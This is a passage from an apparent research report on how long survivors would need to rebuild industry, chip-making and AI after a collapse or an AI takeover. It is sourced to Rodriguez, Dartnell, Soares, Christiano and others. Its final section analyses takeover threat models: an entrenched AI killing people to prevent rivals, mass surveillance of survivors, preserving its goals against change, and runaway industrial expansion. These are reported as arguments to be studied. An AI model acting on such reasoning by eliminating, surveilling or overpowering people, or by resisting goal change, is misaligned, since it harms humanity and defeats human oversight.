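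The only industrial revolution on record came about 10,000 years after farming began. Rodriguez treats it as a random event with the same chance of happening each year. If the average wait is 10,000 years, 90% of waits fall between about 500 and 30,000 years. If Britain was lucky and only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised that early, the average wait is about 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would industrialise than their ancestors did.

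| What would change the pace | Rodriguez's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and salvage | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and objects | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

Dividing the average waits by the combined multiplier gives her best-case guess of 100 to 3,700 years and her pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

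Most of the speed-up comes from the multiplier for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the best-case range becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. The published range is also too narrow, because she divides only the average wait. Dividing the full range of 500 to 30,000 years would give a range of 6 to 11,000 years.

Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She got this range by comparing the recovery time with the low rate at which natural disasters might wipe out humanity, which assumes that nothing else blocks recovery for good. When she published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely.

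The optimistic accounts are not independent. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's work, and the philosopher William MacAskill advised on it. Rodriguez and Dartnell then contributed to MacAskill's book, *What We Owe the Future*.

### Whether history is a good guide

For most of their history, early societies did not know what to invent. Dartnell points out that the Romans could have built a microscope from glass they already knew how to make, if someone had told them how. Survivors would know that germs, engines and electricity exist, and could take apart a generator to see how it works. One reader of Rodriguez's draft therefore guessed that even hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years, 100 to reach the level of ancient Athens and 100 to work through the old diagrams. Another thought most collapsed societies would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. A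 third replied that this ignored how many cheap resources people have already used up.

Countries that industrialised late knew what to copy and moved quickly, but they could also buy technology from countries that already had it. Survivors would have no such suppliers. South Korea was poor and devastated when the Korean War ended in 1953, and Samsung was making memory chips 30 years later. But Samsung licensed its early design from an American company, bought foreign machines and sold the chips abroad. Japan ended its isolation in the 1850s and defeated Russia at sea in 1905, but most of its battleships came from British shipyards.

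Jehn also considers this kind of catch-up. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but he assumes survivors would take 500 years because they would have no industrialised countries to learn from. This seems too pessimistic, because China got knowledge and goods from abroad, and survivors would lose the goods but could keep some of the knowledge.

Survivors would probably need at least about a century to recover a broad industrial economy, and they could probably do it that quickly only if tens of millions of them were literate and trading with each other. If there were few survivors, or their grandchildren could not read, it might take thousands of years. A few centuries seems a reasonable guess for cases in between, though nobody has a good way to test it.

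### Fuel for a second industrial revolution

Before coal, people got most of their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals. Campop (2024), a group of Cambridge historians, calls this the "organic economy", a term from the historian Tony Wrigley. The energy available for work depended on how much sunlight plants could capture. Coal let Britain escape this limit, but *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that a collapsed civilisation could not take the same route because people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels.

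This applies much more to oil than to coal. Dartnell thinks survivors would struggle to find oil, but says there is plenty of coal close enough to the surface for open-cast mining. Rodriguez gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. In *Planning for coal mine closure in the Powder River Basin* (2021), Cohn expects mining in the region to become unprofitable before its huge seams run out. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century.

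But coal in Wyoming would not help survivors in Portugal. Wyoming coal is also a soft type that does not make coke, the fuel for modern blast furnaces, so survivors would need something else to smelt iron. How much coal remains depends on when the collapse comes. According to 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argues that people should stop burning fossil fuels soon, partly so that some remain for anyone who has to rebuild.

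Dartnell (2015) answers the title question of *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* with "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Water and wind can generate electricity with fairly simple machinery, but new solar panels need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. The larger problem is heat for making metal, glass and cement. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight to boil water, but they struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace, according to an extract from the essay in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*.

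Charcoal burns hot enough to smelt iron, and Brazil still uses it to make some of its steel. The limit is the land needed to grow the wood. If a hectare of managed woodland grows four tonnes of dry wood a year, replacing the energy in the 50 million tonnes of coal that Britain mined in 1850 would have taken about 17 million hectares, or four fifths of the island. The same hectare yields about a tonne of charcoal a year, enough to smelt roughly a tonne of iron. A smaller society of a million people who each used 50 kg of new iron a year would therefore need only 50,000 hectares for smelting, a square about 22 km on each side.

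After a collapse, forests would spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two, but Dartnell expects wood to run short again as the population grows, as it did in Elizabethan England. Depleted fuel therefore seems more likely to slow recovery, or limit it to some regions, than to prevent it.

### How many people industry needs

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that 100 people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. In his view, they would have to start with hunting and gathering, and could return to industry only once their farming population was large and dense enough.

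Nobody knows how large that is. England had about six million people when it began to industrialise, and it traded with much of the world. Taking ten million as a rough requirement, the time to reach it is

t = ln(10,000,000 / N₀) / ln(1 + r)

where N₀ is the number of survivors in contact with each other and r is the yearly growth rate.

| Survivors in contact | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
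|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,160 | 580 |
| 10,000 | 690 | 350 |
| 800,000 | 250 | 130 |

World population grew at about 2% a year at its fastest, in the 1960s, when vaccines and antibiotics were spreading. Before 1700 the long-run average was far below 1%. Rodriguez expects survivors to grow faster than early farmers did, because handwashing, latrines and a drink of sugar, salt and clean water for people with diarrhoea save many lives cheaply. Even so, if a disaster killed 99.99% of people, growing back to a large enough population could alone take more than a century. If it killed 99%, about 80 million would remain, which would be more than enough if they could reach each other.

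Small groups also lose skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, but a large population makes up for this because a few pupils turn out better. Rodriguez takes this idea from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Her examples include the Torres Islanders in the Pacific, who lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded. She thinks books would largely prevent such losses, but expects scattered survivors to lose some tacit skills before their numbers recovered.

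### Climate and institutions

Farming began only after the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's level.

Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, replies that warming above 6°C now looks less likely than people once thought, and that even extreme warming would not destroy agriculture worldwide. This is good evidence that people could still farm somewhere, but survivors might not live there, and they could not import grain after a bad harvest. The climate might also have changed in other ways, for instance if a war had filled the sky with soot or an AI's industry had heated the planet before it failed.

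Historians disagree more about institutions. Some think growing markets were enough, and that the Roman Empire or Song China could have industrialised. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that valued invention. Beckstead reports that the economic historian Joel Mokyr goes further, arguing that without certain European habits of science and industry, advanced technology might never have appeared anywhere. On that view, a society that lost those habits might farm for thousands of years without industrialising.

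Rodriguez replies that institutions often outlast buildings and tools. Parts of Roman government and many religious customs have lasted for well over a thousand years. But the Romans' descendants lived among concrete buildings for centuries and mostly did not know how to make more. Dartnell drafted a ten-step guide to starting a democracy but threw it away because he concluded whoever had the biggest gun would decide how to govern.

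Survivors might also reject technology, especially after an AI takeover. Rodriguez thinks this would slow recovery by at most about 10%, because every group would have to keep refusing it, and any that didn't would grow richer and stronger. This argument is strong for steel and electricity but weaker for AI, which a society could refuse to build while keeping nearly everything else.

### What preparation would change

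A *refuge* is a shelter designed to survive a catastrophe and help with the recovery. Beckstead argues that a refuge is worth building only if the people inside would survive and could then do something that other survivors couldn't. He thinks refuges would do little against "runaway AI", which could probably find and destroy them easily.

That judgement applies less well if the AI has broken down or ignores people who have no industry. Condition D would then be more like what Beckstead calls social collapse, in which he expects more than one person in 10,000, or about 800,000 people, to survive. A refuge for 1,000 people would hold about 0.1% of 800,000 survivors, and a similarly small share of the world's food and tools. Its main advantage would be having farmers, machinists, supplies and books in one place while everyone else was scattered. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*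 gives a more hopeful view and discusses refuges that could make food chemically underground, though survivors would have trouble maintaining such equipment for long.

Seed stocks are cheaper and would probably help more people. Many commercial farms sow hybrid seeds, which give high yields for one season but produce uneven and usually poorer crops if farmers replant the harvest. Dartnell suggests keeping warehouses of traditional varieties, whose saved seed grows into similar plants. He would still have farmers grow hybrids, since they help feed billions of people. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, proposes requiring tractors and other essential machines to work without an internet connection.

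Survivors would also need better instructions than an ordinary library provides. Dartnell complains that libraries explain how people do things now, but not how to get there from nothing. His 300-page guide, *The Knowledge*, tries to put the steps in order, and there is a copy in the Svalbard seed vault. But he admits that he made some things look easier than they are, and he left out mathematics almost entirely. He also searched through ten gigabytes of designs for simple village technology and found about 80% of it useless and 5% extremely valuable.

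No one has tested such a manual by having a whole community try to rebuild from it. Dartnell proposed a television series in which engineers and scientists would do this on an island, but nobody made it. A proper test would take years and thousands of people.

A saved AI model could help early on, even in condition D, if someone found a working laptop and a solar panel. It would make sense to ask the model for instructions on local problems and copy them onto paper, because the laptop might last only a few years.

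### From industry to AI chips

An industrial economy is still a long way from making AI. Britain had factories and steam engines by the late eighteenth century, more than 150 years before anyone made a transistor, the tiny switch used to build modern chips.

| Year | What people achieved | Years after the first transistor |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | First transistor, at Bell Labs | 0 |
| 1958 | First integrated circuit, at Texas Instruments | 11 |
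| 1989 | A neural network trained on a workstation reads handwritten postcodes | 42 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 65 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 73 |

The first chip that could train a useful neural network therefore dates from the 1980s or around 2010, depending on what counts as useful. A 1980s chip could train a network to read postcodes, but that would do little to help a society regain influence. The first chips that could train a counter-AI able to write and reason date from closer to 2020.

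Survivors could shorten this, since they would know that silicon works and that large neural networks are worth training. But they would have a smaller market to pay for each new generation of chips. A fair guess seems to be 30 to 70 years from the point when they had reliable electricity, precision machinery and pure chemicals. Those years should be added to Rodriguez's estimates, which are about industrialisation. Jehn's 5,000-year figure already includes them, because his endpoint is a society like today's.

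If recovery took more than a century, few if any of the old chips and drives would still work. Survivors in condition D would then have to reach level 3 before they could run any AI, and they would probably train their first model themselves.

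## Rebuilding against an AI that wants to prevent it

So far, this report has considered shortages, worn-out machines and lost skills, but not deliberate opposition. In conditions A and B, the entrenched AI is still running and might want to stop people from building a counter-AI. The evidence consists of arguments about how such an AI would behave, some estimates of how visible computing equipment is, and arithmetic about how fast an AI-run economy could grow.

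### The rival-AI argument

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI with no concern for people would have a reason to kill them even if it didn't want their resources. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The people alone might not threaten the first AI, but a second superintelligence could. The AI could instead try to monitor everyone and shut down each attempt. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than building a monitoring system that kept working while clever people tried to defeat it.

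Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same argument and predicts that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals would use it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also discuss why an AI would not leave people alone. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, states a premise the argument needs, that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. All three sources come from the same small group, so they amount to one opinion.

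The argument also assumes that people could build a rival that threatens the AI, which is more likely the less they have lost. Soares has in mind people who have just built a superintelligence and still have their datacentres, chip factories and experts, as in condition A soon after the takeover. Survivors in condition B with two salvaged servers could train something like a small model from 2025, which would be a much smaller threat. In condition D they might need centuries to build anything at all.

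### What it would cost to watch people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He thinks a takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he doesn't think a powerful AI would need to kill them for its own safety. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the world's present output is about $100 a year. Christiano makes an exception for weak AI, for which killing people might be the easiest way to win a conflict or to be sure they were harmless.

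Carl Shulman, who has written widely on advanced AI, added that even several superintelligent AI police officers for each person would require few resources. They would be more copies of systems that an AI society already used everywhere, and he thinks running them would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use.

Today, a desktop computer with one large graphics card draws about 0.5 kW, roughly five times the 0.1 kW that a human body uses. If one such computer were used to monitor each survivor, the total power needed would depend heavily on how many people were left.

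| People alive | Power for one watcher each | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4,000 GW | Slightly more than the world's average electricity output |
| 80 million | 40 GW | About 1% of that output |
| 800,000 | 0.4 GW | One fair-sized power station |

An AI that had just taken over a crowded world would not have the resources to watch everyone this closely. It would if few people had survived, or if its economy had grown a hundredfold. Less thorough monitoring, such as one computer for every thousand people, would be feasible from the start, though it would miss more. Soares doesn't estimate the resources needed for either monitoring or killing, so Christiano and Shulman have the better argument about a strong AI, though Soares may still be right about a weak one.

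Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks an AI without total dominance might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people, but might also spare people because it needs human allies for a while. He guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

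An AI has the strongest reason to kill people while it is still weak, which is also when an AI built by survivors to oppose it could do the most to change the outcome. Once it is strong enough to leave people alone safely, they would have little chance of threatening it.

In the same discussion, Soares said he thought it unlikely that people would survive but be "shackled forever to a low tech level". Shulman replied that an AI could give people more than that using few of its resources. Neither expects a long period in which people live freely and build things undetected by the AI.

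### Destroying the means or watching

An AI that wanted no rivals could destroy the resources people would need to build one, or leave them intact and monitor how people used them.

An AI that destroyed all human industry would have less to monitor, but the survivors might rebuild it in one to several centuries. To prevent that, the AI would have to repeat the destruction, keep monitoring anyway or kill everyone. Destroying industry could also hurt the AI if it was not yet self-sufficient.

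Watching does much less damage, because the AI has to act only when someone starts to build. But the watching has to continue for as long as people could build a rival. If the chance of a serious lapse is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is (1 − p)^t.

| Chance of a lapse each year | No lapse in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
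| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even a system with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year would probably fail at least once in its first thousand years. This estimate treats each year as independent and equally risky, so it overstates the survivors' chances if the AI learns from near misses and understates them if its systems decay with age.

A lapse also has to last long enough for people to use it. Someone with the right file could start a saved model in an afternoon. Training a small model on two servers would take 7 to 13 months, restarting an old fab would probably take several years, and building new lithography machines could take two or three decades. An AI that inspected every site once a year would miss many people running saved models but would be very likely to find a new fab.

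### How long a watch could last

Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die and their successors want different things. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could avoid this. An AI's goals would be stored as digital data, so error-correcting codes and multiple copies could preserve them exactly. If some of the AIs started to behave differently, others could compare them with a stored original and restore them. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster. The paper concludes that an institution built this way could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless an outside force stopped it.

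The paper is mainly about institutions that people might set up on purpose, with AIs that reliably do what the institution requires. An entrenched AI would need the same reliability from any improved version of itself or more capable successor. It would have to make sure that they kept its goals, which is the alignment problem its own makers failed to solve. MIRI argues that a goal-directed AI would resist any change to its goals, because a changed AI would no longer pursue the old ones. That would give the AI a motive to preserve its goals, but not the ability. It could avoid the problem by never changing, and it might still be capable enough to monitor people with no industry.

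The entrenched AI might also be a group of systems that start fighting each other. Survivors could get a chance to rebuild during the fighting, but they would be in great danger. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because an AI that stopped to protect people could lose the war.

Nobody has kept an AI system running without human help for even a year, so the case for extreme stability is theoretical. It is fairly convincing for stored data, since copying and checking files is well understood, but weaker for a society of AIs that has to keep mining, manufacturing and making decisions.

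### How visible computing equipment is

Researchers studying how countries could check that others are following an AI agreement have had to ask how easily anyone could hide a large computing project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or datacentres, including satellite images, records of energy use, customs data, inspections and whistleblowers.

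Nearly all the electricity a datacentre uses turns into heat, so large ones need large cooling systems. Epoch AI estimates the power of the biggest datacentres from building permits and satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. Thermal cameras can also detect heat directly. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, flew one over xAI's datacentre in Memphis and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat.

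Small amounts of computing are much harder to detect. The table compares the power needs of some equipment from earlier sections with the average American home's use of about 1.2 kW.

| Equipment | Power | Homes using as much | What survivors could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer with a gaming card | 0.5 kW | Less than half of one | Run a small saved model |
| 16 H100s | 24 kW | 20 | Train a small model of about 2025 quality |
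| 1,000 H100s | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | Surpass the original GPT-4 within a year |
| One fab | 60 MW | 50,000 | Make new chips |
| 200,000 H100s | 280 MW | 230,000 | Match the leading models of late 2026 |

Proposals for verification focus on larger projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips. It identifies six largely independent ways to check them, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, but warns that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of them. A much stricter treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues (2025) at MIRI would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. The two eight-chip servers that could train a model like Snowball have exactly 16 chips, so the treaty would leave them unmonitored.

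Purchase records are incomplete. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little outsiders knew about where chips went.

These studies assume that countries keep secrets from each other and limit what inspectors may see. An entrenched AI in condition A would face no such limits. It would run the power companies, the chipmakers and the networks, so it should find large projects more easily than any government could. It would still have trouble accounting for every gaming card that people bought before the takeover.

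In condition B, the AI would probably have fewer working sensors and records, but also much less activity to search through. Sixteen H100s use too little power to stand out in a working city, but in a region without a grid they might be the largest electrical load for many kilometres.

A fab would be very hard to hide in either condition. Besides power, it needs a large building, a water plant and regular deliveries of unusual chemicals. The closest comparison is perhaps the uranium enrichment plant that the Iranian government began secretly building inside a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence agencies found it before it was finished.

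### How far ahead the AI would be

Even if survivors built a counter-AI undetected, it would face an entrenched AI that had been growing since the takeover. If the entrenched AI's economy doubles every *d* years, it will be 2^(t/d) times as large after *t* years.

| Doubling time | Growth after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold | 1 billion-fold |
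| 2 years | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect such growth to come in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Factories run by robots could then copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

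Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Once machines can do all the work, an economy can make everything it needs to expand, including the workers. Binder uses the tables to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself with 2017 methods. When he allows for construction time, the doubling time is still well under two years.

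Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

The first doubling would take several years, because the robots and many of the machines needed to make them don't exist yet. If it took four years and each later doubling took one, the AI's economy would be about 130,000 times as large after 20 years, rather than a million times. If the AI ruined part of the world while taking over, it would start from a smaller base and might need longer.

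There are good reasons to doubt the one-year figure. No national economy has sustained anything close to that pace. China's grew by about 10% a year for three decades, doubling every seven years. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. American tank production, however, reached a pace of more than quadrupling each year. Output of a single product can grow that fast by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do.

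Mines are another possible obstacle, since they take years to open. An AI could get around this by starting many at once. If its economy doubled every year and a mine took three years to build, it would need to plan for eight times its current needs. Binder thinks it could spare the resources, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. He expects cheap oil to run out, and says an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

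Some jobs might still need people. Binder replies that if humans had to do only one task in 20, they could stop doing the others, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. By the same reasoning, Lee's last 1% would allow 100-fold growth, provided people could move to where the work was.

Energy sets a firmer limit. The world now uses about 20 TW. If energy use grew in step with output, a thousandfold increase would take 20,000 TW, more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If that energy came from nuclear power or from space, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 10°C. A million-fold increase would need about a hundred times that sunlight, so most of the growth would have to happen off Earth. The largest numbers in the growth table are therefore not forecasts. But with a doubling time of one year, an AI that didn't restrain itself could still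 make the Earth too hot for people within about a decade of starting to expand, long before survivors could build a lithography machine.

An AI might not expand this fast. Greenblatt points out that some AIs might not care about growth or might dislike change. Survivors would then have much more time, and their situation might be closer to the bottom row of the growth table.

If survivors eventually automated their own economy, they still might not catch up. Binder notes that when economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production. The gap stays fourfold as long as both grow at the same rate. At that rate, a 20-year delay would leave a million-fold gap, and survivors could close it only if the AI's economy stopped growing and the AI left them enough land, energy and materials.

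### What survivors could reach

The table gives a judgement for each level of rebuilding, assuming the AI wants to prevent a rival and is competent enough to try.

| Level | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: run a saved model | Possible with small models, in private | Likely somewhere |
| 2: train a new model | Small models at most | Small models, or larger ones if the AI is weak |
| 3: make older chips | Only if the AI allows it | Only during a lapse of several years |
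| 4: make leading-edge chips | Only if the AI allows it | Practically impossible |

Level 1 would be the hardest to prevent, because the equipment is common and uses little power. The entrenched AI would also have the least reason to prevent it, since a saved model stays as capable as it was on the day of the takeover, while the entrenched AI could keep improving. People could still use a saved model for things they wouldn't trust the entrenched AI with, such as medical advice or an independent account of history.

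Survivors' best chance of building something that mattered would come soon after the takeover, in condition B. An AI with a few damaged sites and poor robots might not grow for years, and it might be as short of spare parts as the survivors were. If both sides had a few thousand chips, a model trained by survivors could significantly affect which side recovered first. The takeover AI's weakness would also give it a strong reason to attack them.

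An AI with a large and growing economy might let people run models and even operate a chip factory, because it could monitor them easily and nothing they made would threaten it. People could therefore reach a high level of rebuilding and have their own AI again while the takeover remained permanent.
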